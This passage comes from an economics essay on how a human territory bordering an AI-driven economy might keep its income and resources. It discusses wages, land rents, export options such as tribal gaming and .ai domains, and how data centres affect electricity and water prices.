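With illustrative exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wage falls by about 7 percent each time labour and capital double together, and halves after ten doublings. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years. He expects the offset to end eventually because technology has physical limits, and even 1 percent annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Before machines, wages had a floor because starvation shrank the workforce, which pushed wages back up. If AI can replace people completely, wages can fall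 as low as the cost of running the AI.

But landowners gain under the same equation. After ten doublings, output has grown 512-fold on the same amount of land, and so has the rent on each hectare. Someone who used to earn $20,000 in wages and $1,000 in ground rent now gets $10,000 in wages and $512,000 in rent. A neighbour without land has only the $10,000 and can't afford a plot that once rented for $1,000 a year. The exact multiple depends on the made-up exponents, and rents would rise less if machines found ways to need less land. Barnett says that he is forecasting wages and that people might live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

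Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, criticises the theory itself. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he gives a standard example with hot dogs and buns, in which trade saves one country an hour of work and the other country five hours. He accepts the arithmetic but objects that the theory assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. It was not always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on, and the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land Native Americans lived on.

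People without land would find it very hard to compete with outside firms for it. Suppose a hectare yields five tonnes of grain a year, and an outside firm offers annual rent worth ten tonnes to put servers on it. A tenant farmer who offered the entire harvest as rent would still lose the hectare, and greater skill or effort is unlikely to close a gap that large.

The same numbers favour people who own the hectare, as long as their title holds. They can accept the ten tonnes and stop farming, or decline the offer and keep growing five. By Yudkowsky's comparison, the neighbour then has a motive to take the land, and whether it could is more a question of security than of trade. Within its border, the territory can also set the limit Smith asks for by legally reserving some land for human use. Machines then cannot bid that land away from the people who live on it, however profitable they become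 elsewhere.

### Trading with each other

A common reply is that people whom AI has priced out of work could trade with one another. The farmer would feed the carpenter, the carpenter would mend the nurse's roof, and AI would at worst leave them as well off as they were before it existed.

The reply is sound for a group that holds the land and materials it needs, but it can fail for individuals in the group. Suppose the farmer owns the only hectare, harvests five tonnes, pays the carpenter and the nurse three tonnes between them, and keeps two. The outside firm then makes its offer of ten tonnes. The farmer leases out the field, lives on imported food and perhaps hires a better medical service from outside. The carpenter and the nurse can still exchange repairs and nursing care with each other, but they have no land on which to grow food.

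Together, the three now have ten tonnes instead of five. A tax of three tonnes on the lease would let the carpenter and the nurse eat as well as before and leave the farmer with seven. Forbidding the lease would also protect the carpenter and the nurse, but the three would have five fewer tonnes a year between them. People trading freely would not produce either rule.

### How the fallback decays

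Trade is safest for a territory that could manage without it. Trading gradually weakens that ability, because people stop practising the skills needed to produce what they can buy cheaply.

Trade can quickly change what an economy produces. After Japan opened, imported cloth and yarn forced as much as a fifth of the labour force out of making cotton textiles, according to an estimate that Bernhofen and Brown report. By the early 1870s, the country was exporting over 90 percent of its tea. New tea bushes took four years to become fully productive, and returning to cotton would presumably have taken time too. Skills may be slower to rebuild than plantations. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years until computing power becomes scarce again. By then, the medical schools would have withered away.

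The population can also grow to depend on trade. If imported fertiliser lets the territory feed a million people on land that would otherwise feed 600,000, a return to autarky would cause famine rather than just a lower standard of living. Kemp (2003) pointed out in *International Trade Without Autarkic Equilibria* that a wealthy trading country may have no autarkic equilibrium, meaning no set of prices at which its economy would balance without trade. In that case, the usual comparison between trade and autarky can't be made.

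The gains-from-trade proof holds in any single year because it assumes only that residents can still do what they did before. Over thirty years, that assumption becomes false. Samuelson's floor of 0.5 also falls if Americans forget how to make good 2.

A weaker fallback also exposes the territory to higher prices while trade continues. At the start, no seller can charge more than 100 tonnes for a device, because residents would build their own at any higher price. If they have lost their tools and a home-built device would take 10,000 hours, a seller without competitors can charge up to 500 tonnes. For a drug that nobody in the territory can make, the only limit on the price is what patients can pay.

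Keeping some capacity to make a good takes much less labour than being self-sufficient in it. A territory that needs 100 devices a year can import them all for 4,000 hours of farm work or build them all in 200,000 hours. If it imports 99 and builds one, the total is 5,960 hours. That is about 50% more labour than importing them all, but it keeps one full-time device-maker, who can train others. The device-maker has to use local materials and tools that the territory can repair, because a workshop that assembles imported parts would have to close soon after the imports stopped.

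## Finding something to sell

The example territory has to earn $2 billion a year from exports, even though the digital economy next door can make almost anything the territory offers more cheaply. Comparative advantage identifies what residents can produce at the smallest disadvantage, but somebody outside still has to want it. Moravec worried that service workers would run out of customers because robots don't buy services, and a whole territory could have the same problem.

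Suppose residents spend 60 cents of every dollar on one another's work and 40 cents on imports. A baker who earns a dollar from outside the territory pays 60 cents of it to a roofer, who pays 36 cents to a nurse. After five rounds of spending, less than eight cents is left in the territory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel described the same outflow of money from humans to machines in general. People pay one another for services but also buy automated goods, while machines that build factories for other machines have no use for a coffee made by a human barista.

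Moravec compared future service workers to the townspeople of feudal times. The most prosperous sold fine goods directly to the gentry, and a larger number lived less well by trading with one another. A territory that sells only to itself can live like those poorer townspeople if it has enough land, but it has no export income to pay for imports such as insulin.

### Who the customers would be

The most likely customers are humans living outside, who would have dividends, rents or stipends to spend. Ten million of them could supply the $2 billion by spending $200 each. Ten thousand very rich people could supply the same amount by spending $200,000 each, but the territory might then lose a noticeable part of its income if tastes changed among a few hundred friends. It therefore matters a great deal to the territory how widely wealth is spread among humans outside, though it can't control this.

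Digital minds might also buy human work if they had human tastes. Hanson's ems would presumably have such tastes, since they are copies of human brains, but their low wages would leave them little to spend. Speed is another obstacle, because an em that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience an hour-long live concert as about six weeks. It would probably prefer a recording, which the digital economy can copy for free.

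Firms might buy from the territory even if they have no preference for anything human. A firm might pay to register a company, license a product or settle a dispute under the territory's law, but only if courts and other firms outside the territory recognised the result.

### Goods valued because a human made them

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that human involvement will become scarce once machines can make everything else. He describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft. As automated goods get cheaper, he expects people to spend much of the money they save on this sector.

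Imas's main precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. People could eat only so much, so as food became cheaper they spent more on manufactured goods and then on services. He cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

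In an experiment, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, picked at random, could not have it. In Imas's later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more, apparently because they felt that AI work could always be reproduced.

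These results show that some buyers will pay extra for a human origin, but not how much of their budgets households would spend on it, or whether the premium would survive among people who had grown up with excellent machine-made art. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas said that economists lack the data they need most, on how much more people would pay for each service if a human stayed involved. He accepted that his argument fails if humans turn out to be like horses, which people replaced without caring how the carriage moved.

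Even if Imas is right about rich economies, the territory needs exports, and most relational work is hard to export. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such work, but a nurse or childcare worker usually has to be in the same room as the customer, so the territory would have to bring customers in. At $200 per visitor per day, it would need 10 million visitor-days a year to earn $2 billion, or about 27,000 visitors on an average day. That is fewer than three visitors for every hundred of the territory's million residents, who could look after them fairly easily.

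Crafts can be exported, but each piece has to be different to earn the premium for exclusivity. If 100,000 residents each made 100 one-off objects a year and sold them for $200 apiece, they would earn the full $2 billion, or $20,000 each before the cost of materials. Residents could feasibly make that many, but they might not find buyers for 10 million handmade objects every year.

The territory would also compete with people outside it who sell human work. They can pour coffee and carve bowls too, and those who live on dividends may do it for pleasure and charge almost nothing. The territory could, however, offer proof of origin. If its law banned advanced machines, a bowl labeled as made there would be more credibly handmade than one from a workshop next to a robot factory. But a perfect machine-made fake would look the same, so the label would be worth little unless courts outside the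 territory punished people who forged it.

### How large the market could be

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that human work will keep a large share of spending. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), his essay on the question, starts with a case in which human work does very well. A person's satisfaction, u, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices match the value of one more unit to the buyer. Human work then gets 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By that point, people have so many machine-made goods that they would much rather have a concert ticket than more of the same.

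Trammell objects that people don't just get more of the same goods as they grow richer. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used this equation to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Arts, entertainment and recreation together now account for only 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 percent. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today because other firms kept inventing new drinks, not because anyone made a better Coke. AI could invent new products much faster.

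Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's work includes filling out insurance forms, which a machine can take over, and telling patients their diagnosis, which they may want a human to do. If patients will pay extra to hear it from a human, medicine belongs in the relational sector, and that sector is far larger than the arts.

But Trammell is writing about labour's share of a growing economy, whereas the territory needs a fixed sum. If humans outside had a combined income of $1,000 trillion a year and spent one ten-thousandth of it on human-made things, they would spend $100 billion, and the territory would need 2 percent of that. So it could do well even if Trammell is right about the share.

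Trammell's argument about time points to a more serious threat to demand for human work. Listening to a human musician takes up an evening that the listener could spend on something else. If machine entertainment becomes good enough, people would stay at home even if concert tickets were free, just as most people wouldn't go back to travelling on horseback if they were offered a free horse. Demand for human work could then fall to zero, and cutting prices would not help. Handmade objects are less exposed than performances because they take up little of the owner's time, though Trammell points out that they take up space in the home.

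### Selling what only a government can grant

A government can also sell permissions that no private firm can issue, however good its machines are. These permissions cost almost nothing to produce, so nearly all of their price is rent.

Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people, happens to have the two-letter country code AI, so it controls internet addresses that end in .ai, which technology companies like to use. Sales of these addresses brought its government about $32 million in 2023 and $39 million in 2024, when they supplied almost a quarter of public revenue. The 2024 figure is around $2,400 per resident, more than the $2,000 of exports per resident that the example territory needs. But the same amount spread over a million people would be $39 each.

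No other government can issue a .ai address, but a company can choose a different ending. Anguilla's income from these addresses depends on ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system, and on the fashion for AI. It also depends on humans reading addresses, because software agents looking for one another would have no obvious reason to pay extra for a memorable name.

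Pacific states sell access to tuna. International law gives each coastal state control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and Tuvalu's licence income comes from this right. Tuna swim between these zones, so a foreign fleet could once bargain with each government separately and fish wherever the fee was lowest. Eight countries, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, now limit the total number of fishing days and charge at least $8,000 for each. Their combined income from fishing access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year. The fish did not become much more valuable in that time, so the increase came mainly from the countries no longer undercutting one another.

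Selling citizenship is easier to copy, since any recognised state can issue passports. St Kitts and Nevis, which started selling citizenship in 1984, asks for a contribution of at least $250,000. After years of competition, it and three other Caribbean countries agreed in 2024 not to charge less than $200,000. St Kitts and Nevis's income from the programme still fell from roughly a fifth of GDP in 2023 to less than a tenth in 2024.

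People who buy citizenship mainly want visa-free travel to other countries, which those countries can withdraw. The European Union ended it for citizens of Vanuatu in 2024 because Vanuatu was selling passports. To earn $2 billion a year from citizenships at $200,000 each, a self-governing territory would have to admit 10,000 new citizens a year. After ten years, one citizen in eleven would have bought their citizenship, and if the buyers could vote, the other citizens would have less control over their government.

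### Tribal gaming

Gambling on Native American reservations is the largest example of a territory earning income from a legal privilege inside a much richer neighbour. Tribes had tried other exports first. According to *The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act and Its Effects* (Akee, Spilde and Taylor, 2015), some used federal grants to build motels, industrial parks and malls, many of which failed because they suited grant-makers' fashions better than local demand. Unlike gambling, these businesses had no legal advantage over competitors in the nearest town.

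The legal foundation is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987). The Cabazon Band, with 25 enrolled members, and the Morongo Band, with about 730, ran bingo halls in southern California. Most players came from outside the reservations, and the profits were the tribes' only income. California let charities run bingo games if their staff were unpaid and no prize exceeded $250, and it wanted to apply the same rules to the tribes.

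The tribes won six to three. Congress had given California power to enforce its criminal prohibitions on reservations, but no general power to regulate business there. The state ran its own lottery, allowed betting on horses and did not dispute that it had more than 400 card rooms, so the court concluded that California regulated gambling rather than prohibiting it. The court also gave weight to the federal government's interest in making tribes self-sufficient.

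The tribes were in effect selling bigger prizes than California let anyone else offer. If the state had banned gambling completely, the ban would have applied on the reservations too. If it had let everyone run high-stakes bingo, players would have had little reason to drive to the reservations. The income depended on California allowing some gambling but restricting it, and the tribes had no control over that law.

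The tribes had no control over Congress either. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that tribal sovereignty is subordinate to the federal government and that Congress can apply state law to reservations if it does so expressly. In 1988, Congress passed the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. It left traditional games to the tribes, had tribes and a new federal commission jointly supervise bingo, and required a tribe that wanted a full casino to negotiate an agreement, called a compact, with its state.

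The compacts restricted what tribes could do, but they also reassured lenders. Spilde and Taylor (2013), in *Economic Evidence on the Effects of the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act*, say the predictability of successful compacts made the necessary investment possible. Annual revenue grew from about $100 million in 1988 to $28 billion in 2013. It reached a record $46.2 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to the National Indian Gaming Commission's *FY 2025 Gross Gaming Revenue Report* (2026). This is the amount gamblers lost, before the casinos paid wages and other costs.

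About 9 percent of the 545 casino operations earned 56 percent of the revenue, averaging roughly $500 million each. The smallest 54 percent earned about 5 percent, averaging roughly $8 million each. Location explains much of the difference. The commission's Sacramento region has 88 operations that average $144 million, while its Rapid City region, on the thinly populated northern plains, has 44 that average $10 million. The legal privilege is similar in both places, but far fewer customers live within driving distance of Rapid City.

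Incomes on reservations have risen since the Act. Akee and colleagues report that real income per person among Native Americans on reservations rose by 49 percent between the 1990 census and surveys from 2006 to 2010, while the American average rose by 8 percent. Income per person on reservations was still only $11,406, compared with $26,893 nationally. These figures include reservations without casinos and reflect everything else that changed in those years, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from gambling.

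*The Social and Economic Impact of Native American Casinos* (Evans and Topoleski, 2002) came closer to isolating the effect by comparing tribes before and after they opened casinos. Four years after an opening, employment had risen by 26 percent, and the share of adults who had jobs but were poor had fallen by 14 percent. Tribes near large cities had the most to gain, so a remote tribe would probably gain less.

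### When the neighbour changes the rules

Tribal casinos still depend on decisions in Washington. The Iowa Tribe of Oklahoma opened a Harrah's-branded casino in April 2026 and planned for Harrah's parent company to run it. The contract needed approval from the head of the federal gaming commission, but that post had been vacant since January. Peters (2026), in *Watchdog for $46 billion tribal gambling industry can't enforce the law*, reported in August that the tribe's small government staff was running the 175,000-square-foot casino itself while still paying Harrah's a fee. The president hadn't nominated anyone to the post, which was enough to stall the plan without any opposition to the tribe.

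Copying is a bigger threat. Kalshi, an online prediction market, sells contracts that pay out according to the result of a sports match, and says they are financial products under federal law. Customers can buy them on a phone without visiting a casino. By August, at least eight tribes had sued prediction markets, arguing that these companies were taking illegal bets on tribal land and in states where tribes have exclusive gambling rights.

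The tribes have done well in court. In September, a federal appeals court found that tribes in California would probably win their case, and described Kalshi's contracts as the "stuff" of sports betting, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Greenlights Blocking Kalshi Contracts On Tribal Land*. On 4 November, a judge barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts on the lands of two of those tribes. The next day, the federal agency that regulates futures markets issued guidance that exchanges generally cannot restrict customers by location within the United States, and gave them 30 days to remove such restrictions or explain why they could not, according to Oxendine's *Indian Gaming Prediction Markets and Legal Challenges* (2026).

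On 23 November, four New Mexico tribes won a similar order against Kalshi. Kalshi had argued that tribes cannot enforce their gambling laws against an outside company that operates beyond their land, but the judge gave it 14 days to stop serving people on the four tribes' land (Oxendine, 2026, *Four New Mexico tribes secure court order blocking Kalshi sports contracts*).

These orders protect tribal authority better than tribal income. A casino earns most of its money from people who live elsewhere and drive in. The New Mexico order stops these customers from using Kalshi on the reservation, but it doesn't cover them at home in Albuquerque. To protect the income, the tribes need federal or state governments to restrict Kalshi outside the reservations as well.

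### Judging a proposed export

Before relying on an export, a designer should find out who would buy it, how easily others could copy it and who could forbid it. For example, the digital economy's law might require a human to approve certain medical and legal decisions made by AI, and the territory's residents might expect to earn $500 million a year from giving these approvals.

The buyers would be firms that were legally required to get a human signature and didn't care whose it was. Any qualified person outside the territory could also provide one, so competition would push the price down to whatever the poorest of them would accept. Lawmakers could also repeal the requirement, and every firm that paid for signatures would have a reason to ask them to. The business might be worth having for a few years, but the territory should not depend on it to pay for essentials such as insulin.

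The territory could sell holidays, which would be hard to copy because an outside firm can't reproduce a particular valley and the people who live in it. This trade would still be at risk if the neighbour could close the road.

A small annual risk also adds up. An export with a 5 percent chance of being banned each year has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. Splitting the $2 billion among four exports of $500 million helps if a different authority controls each export and the authorities decide independently. The chance of losing all four in the same year is then about one in 160,000. If one legislature can ban all four at once, the chance may still be as high as one in 20.

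## Guarding against rising prices for energy, land and water

The example territory could sell everything it planned to and still run short of money if its imports became more expensive. Energy and materials are the most likely to rise in price, because the digital economy needs them too. Tablets get cheaper as machines improve, but adding machines increases demand for electricity, copper and land.

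### Who loses when a price rises

A higher price hurts buyers and helps sellers, and many people are both. To a first approximation,

change in income = (quantity sold − quantity used) × change in price

A net seller is someone who sells more of a good than they use, counting food they grow for themselves as both sold and used. If the price of grain rises by $100 a tonne, a farmer who grows ten tonnes and eats one is a net seller and gains $900, while a nurse who grows none and eats one loses $100.

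The example territory buys $2 billion of energy and materials a year and sells none. If their price doubles, the same quantities cost $4 billion, and total imports rise from $6 billion to $8 billion. The extra $2 billion equals everything the territory earns from exports. If it also sold $3 billion of energy and materials a year at the old price, while still buying $2 billion, the same doubling would make it $1 billion a year richer.

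The rule is less exact for large changes because people adjust. If residents respond by using a quarter less, the bill rises to only $3 billion. They are still about $1.75 billion worse off, because they pay $1 billion more and live in colder houses.

The territory is a net seller of land, earning $1 billion a year from leases. If rents doubled along with energy and materials prices, and the leases allowed the increase, the territory would recover half its loss. Rents would have to triple to cancel the loss.

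Higher prices may hurt some residents even if the territory as a whole breaks even. If a dam generates exactly as much power as the territory uses, a doubling in the price of power leaves the territory's total income unchanged but moves money from households to the dam's owners.

### Going hungry when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) studied an extreme case of this, the Bengal famine of 1943. He estimated that about 3 million people died, although by his figures the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

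The price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. Military spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, where many workers also got subsidised food through their employers. Farm labourers' wages did not keep up, so their pay bought far less rice. Barbers faced the same higher prices and also lost business, because hungry customers put off haircuts. Sharecroppers, whose pay was a share of the rice crop, fared much better.

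Sen argued that people eat what they have a legal claim to, which he called their entitlement. It consists of what they can grow, receive as a gift, or get by trading their labour and possessions. A change in prices can make an entitlement collapse even when the shops have food and nobody steals or breaks a contract.

Critics, including Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger, argue that the official statistics Sen used were poor and that the harvest was much worse than he thought. If so, food shortage contributed more to the Bengal famine than Sen believed, though it would still not explain why labourers starved while sharecroppers mostly survived.

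The territory's residents would be exposed in the same way if they lived by selling services to one another. A music teacher could lose pupils in the same month that heating became unaffordable. The sharecroppers' experience suggests paying part of each resident's income in goods. If the government guaranteed everyone 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, the guarantee would cost $200 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and $400 million if the price doubled. The guarantee would therefore move the risk from households to the treasury.

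### How scarce resources could become

Barnett expects the fixed supply of land to push wages down eventually, and he names energy as a second long-run limit. He points out that the resources in farmland could be turned into computer hardware, so enough AIs could bid up the price of land until food became expensive.

In Noahpinion, Smith writes that energy is the main resource people and AI would compete for. He thinks AI's owners could in principle bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food, though he expects most governments to step in first. The territory's government could step in only for energy it controls.

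In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel are much less worried about near-term scarcity. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, far less than in the distant past. They presume that this share will approach 100 percent if machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they think it may stay low for a long time. Land is still cheap in places. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

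Natural resources can become expensive even if they earn only a small share of world income. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and resources still earned 5 percent of income, payments to their owners would also grow a hundredfold. If machines were using ten times as many resources by then, each unit would cost about ten times as much. A territory living on fixed rents could not pay that, though one whose income had grown with the world economy could do so easily.

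If digital minds crowd into a few cities, as Hanson predicted in the MIT IDE interview, remote land could stay cheap for a while. That would help farmers but hurt a territory that hopes to live on income from leasing its land. Crowding would do less to keep fuel and copper cheap, because they can be shipped to the cities.

Shulman, who wrote with Bostrom on dividing resources with digital minds, thinks there is room for enormous growth in energy use. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he estimated that capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. That is hundreds of times what people use today, and enough to run 50,000 computers, each as efficient as a human brain. According to the interview's introduction, waste heat is the hardest limit to engineer around and will probably push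 industry off the planet, where there is far more solar energy. A machine economy that produced more heat than the Earth could radiate into space would make the planet uninhabitable.

These forecasts mostly concern the long run, but prices can also jump sooner, when demand grows faster than anyone can build power plants.

### What data centres have done to electricity prices

The best current evidence comes from American electricity markets, though researchers disagree about it. Prices have risen most sharply in the area run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for about 67 million people in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available, and it sets the price in auctions normally held three years ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that this price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year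 starting in mid-2024 to $269.92 for the next year. The latest auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, set it at $325.00.

The market's independent monitor estimates data centres' contribution by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without their existing and forecast demand. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. Wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, about 11 percent more than the $103.40 it would have cost without data centres' effect on these auctions.

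That is less than a third of the increase since the first half of 2025, when wholesale power cost $76.16. Most of the increase came from the cost of electricity itself, not from payments for availability, and the monitor's estimate does not include data centres' effect on that electricity cost. The auction totals also overstate what customers pay because, as Power Magazine explains, the auction price does not apply to power that utilities generate themselves or buy under separate contracts.

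Data centres that do not exist yet accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that an extra purchase of 6,800 megawatts might shrink to as little as 630. In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). Households can therefore pay more because a neighbour plans data centres, even if it never builds them.

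By contrast, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that doubling a state's data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They attribute this to the grid's large fixed costs, such as poles and wires, which a big new customer helps pay for.

Data centres may choose states where power is cheap, so Watten and colleagues needed something that affects where companies build but does not otherwise affect electricity prices. They used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947, because data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow highways. The method is ingenious, but the evidence is not very strong. Planned highways predict data centres only weakly over the full period, although they used a test designed for that problem.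 Because the 1947 plan never changes, the method also has to compare different states, which may differ in other ways. A simpler comparison within states over time found almost no effect on prices.

Other studies of retail prices are also fairly reassuring. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis, summarised by the American Public Power Association, found that real prices fell from 2019 to 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that PJM was an exception. It also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found rates rose slightly on average after data centres first arrived in a group of counties.

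The two sides conflict less than they appear to. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the first of PJM's high auction prices took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. New demand lowers average prices while a grid has room to grow, and raises them when supply can't keep up. In PJM's latest auction, only 525 megawatts of the capacity that won contracts was new or upgraded.

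Owners of power plants may be slow to end a shortage. *AI for AI* (2026) models the Texas electricity market and finds that the average wholesale price would roughly double within a decade if data centres grew as projected and nobody added supply. Investors in the model do build new plants, but each one lowers the price their existing plants earn, so they gradually stop building even as demand keeps growing.

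Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, allowed for new construction when they simulated the Texas grid with 371 announced data centre projects, which would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68 percent of the increase and new transmission lines the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather they assume.

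The effect also depends on where the demand is. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts of demand near Houston leaves 34.5 gigawatt-hours unmet over a season. Adding the same amount at Childress, a small town in north Texas, leaves more than 500 times as much unmet. A data centre that causes little trouble near a large city could therefore cause severe shortages in a territory at the end of a weak power line.

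### Comparing the defences

Suppose half of the example territory's $2 billion for energy and materials buys 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity at 10 cents each. If the outside price doubles, this electricity costs $1 billion more.

Generating all of it at home would eliminate that loss, because the territory would no longer be a net buyer. If home generation costs 12 cents, the territory pays an extra $200 million a year while outside power is cheap and saves $800 million a year when the outside price doubles. On average, this pays off if the price is doubled in more than one year out of five. The plants must not run on imported fuel, or the territory would be exposed to fuel prices instead of power prices. Solar panels need no fuel, but they would cover about 100 square kilometres, and the territory would have to import replacements every few decades.

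The territory could generate just the electricity it needs for hospitals, water pumps and basic heating, and import the rest. Generating those 3 billion kilowatt-hours at home would cost only $60 million a year more than importing them. Residents would still lose money if prices rose, but everyone would keep basic heating.

Storage is better suited to short spikes than to lasting increases. In PJM, wholesale power cost $191 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and $85 in March, so a buyer who could have waited two months would have saved more than half. But if batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, storing even one day of the territory's electricity would require about $2.7 billion worth. The cost was also high in a larger system modelled by Zhou and colleagues. With no new transmission lines and no gas plants beside the data centres, the model added about 78 gigawatts of batteries,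 and the total investment cost $16.7 billion a year instead of $4.5 billion.

Food and fuel are much cheaper to store. At 300 kilograms per person and $250 a tonne, a year's grain for a million people costs $75 million, plus the cost of silos and of replacing grain before it spoils. This reserve would give the territory time to plant more or find another supplier, but the territory would have to refill the silos at the new price.

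With a long-term contract, the territory can fix the price of electricity without building anything. It might agree to pay 11 cents per kilowatt-hour for 15 years, which costs $100 million a year more than buying at today's price. If the market price rises to 20 cents, the contract saves $900 million a year. If the digital economy makes power so abundant that the price falls to 5 cents, the territory overpays by $600 million a year. The more the price rises, the more reason the seller has to break the contract, so its value depends on whether a court can enforce it. A price clause also cannot prevent supplies from being cut off for political reasons.

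Export limits keep local goods from going to richer buyers outside. Suppose the territory's farmers grow 400,000 tonnes of grain, residents eat 300,000, and the outside price doubles from $250 to $500 a tonne. With free trade, farmers earn an extra $100 million and residents pay an extra $75 million for food. The territory gains $25 million, but its poorest people may go hungry. A complete export ban would keep food cheap but lose $50 million in sales.

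An export tax of $250 a tonne works better than a ban. A farmer who sells outside for $500 keeps $250, so the price at home also stays at $250. The government collects $25 million on the 100,000 tonnes exported, and food bills don't rise. But farmers have no reason to grow more grain, even though it has become more valuable. A neighbour can also limit its exports to the territory. In 1943 other Indian provinces restricted grain exports to protect their own residents, which made it harder to get food into Bengal.

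Caps on outside use limit how much of the territory's power, water or land its tenants can take. If half of the $1 billion in lease income comes from data centres that draw on the local grid, refusing them could cost up to $500 million a year. Requiring them to bring their own power would probably cost less. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, allowing gas plants beside the data centres cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. PJM's monitor has proposed a similar rule, according to Utility Dive, under which data centres would contract for their own generation. Those that couldn't would buy power in separate auctions under 15-year contracts, so other customers would not pay for wrong forecasts.

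But a cap inside the territory doesn't limit demand outside it. Shulman expects some governments, such as the United Arab Emirates, to welcome unlimited construction because the profits would be enormous. Tenants that the territory turned away could build in such countries or just across the border, and they would still bid up the price of the fuel and copper that the territory imports.

### Heat and water across the border

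Some harms reach residents without any change in price, so being a net seller does not protect against them. A water shortage is the most likely example. Smith notes that agribusiness in the western United States uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

Underground water is harder to defend because a neighbour can take it without crossing the border. Suppose an aquifer lies under both sides of the border and refills by 200 million cubic metres a year. Residents pump 80 million and outside firms pump 100 million, so the water level does not fall. Then the outside firms double their pumping to cool new data centres, and the aquifer starts losing 80 million cubic metres a year. If it holds 1.6 billion cubic metres of usable water, that water will run out in 20 years. On their own, residents could stop the decline only by giving up all their pumping.

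Desalination could replace the 80 million cubic metres if the territory had a coast. At about $1 per cubic metre, that would cost $80 million a year, which is affordable for household use. It would not save most farms, because a tonne of grain worth $250 takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres of water to grow. Irrigating it entirely with desalinated water would cost about $1,000, four times what the grain is worth. Desalination also takes a lot of electricity, so a territory that relies on it needs to generate more of its own.

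A treaty limiting pumping on both sides would be much cheaper, but the territory would need something to offer in return. It would bargain from a stronger position before the outside firms built anything, because they would then only have to change their plans to meet the limit. It would also need its own monitoring wells near the border to check whether the neighbour was keeping to the limit.

A local treaty cannot protect the territory from heat produced elsewhere. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. At Shulman's million watts per person, total energy use would be close to 10 quadrillion watts, or about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 3 watts per square metre. Solar panels on the ground would add less than the full 20 watts, because the ground would have absorbed much of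 that sunlight anyway, but fusion plants or power beamed from space would add all of it.

A territory that sold energy to this economy would get richer but also hotter. It could spend some of the money on cooling houses and hospitals, but it couldn't cool its fields. A designer who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to prefer a cool site, even if a hot desert would earn more from solar leases.

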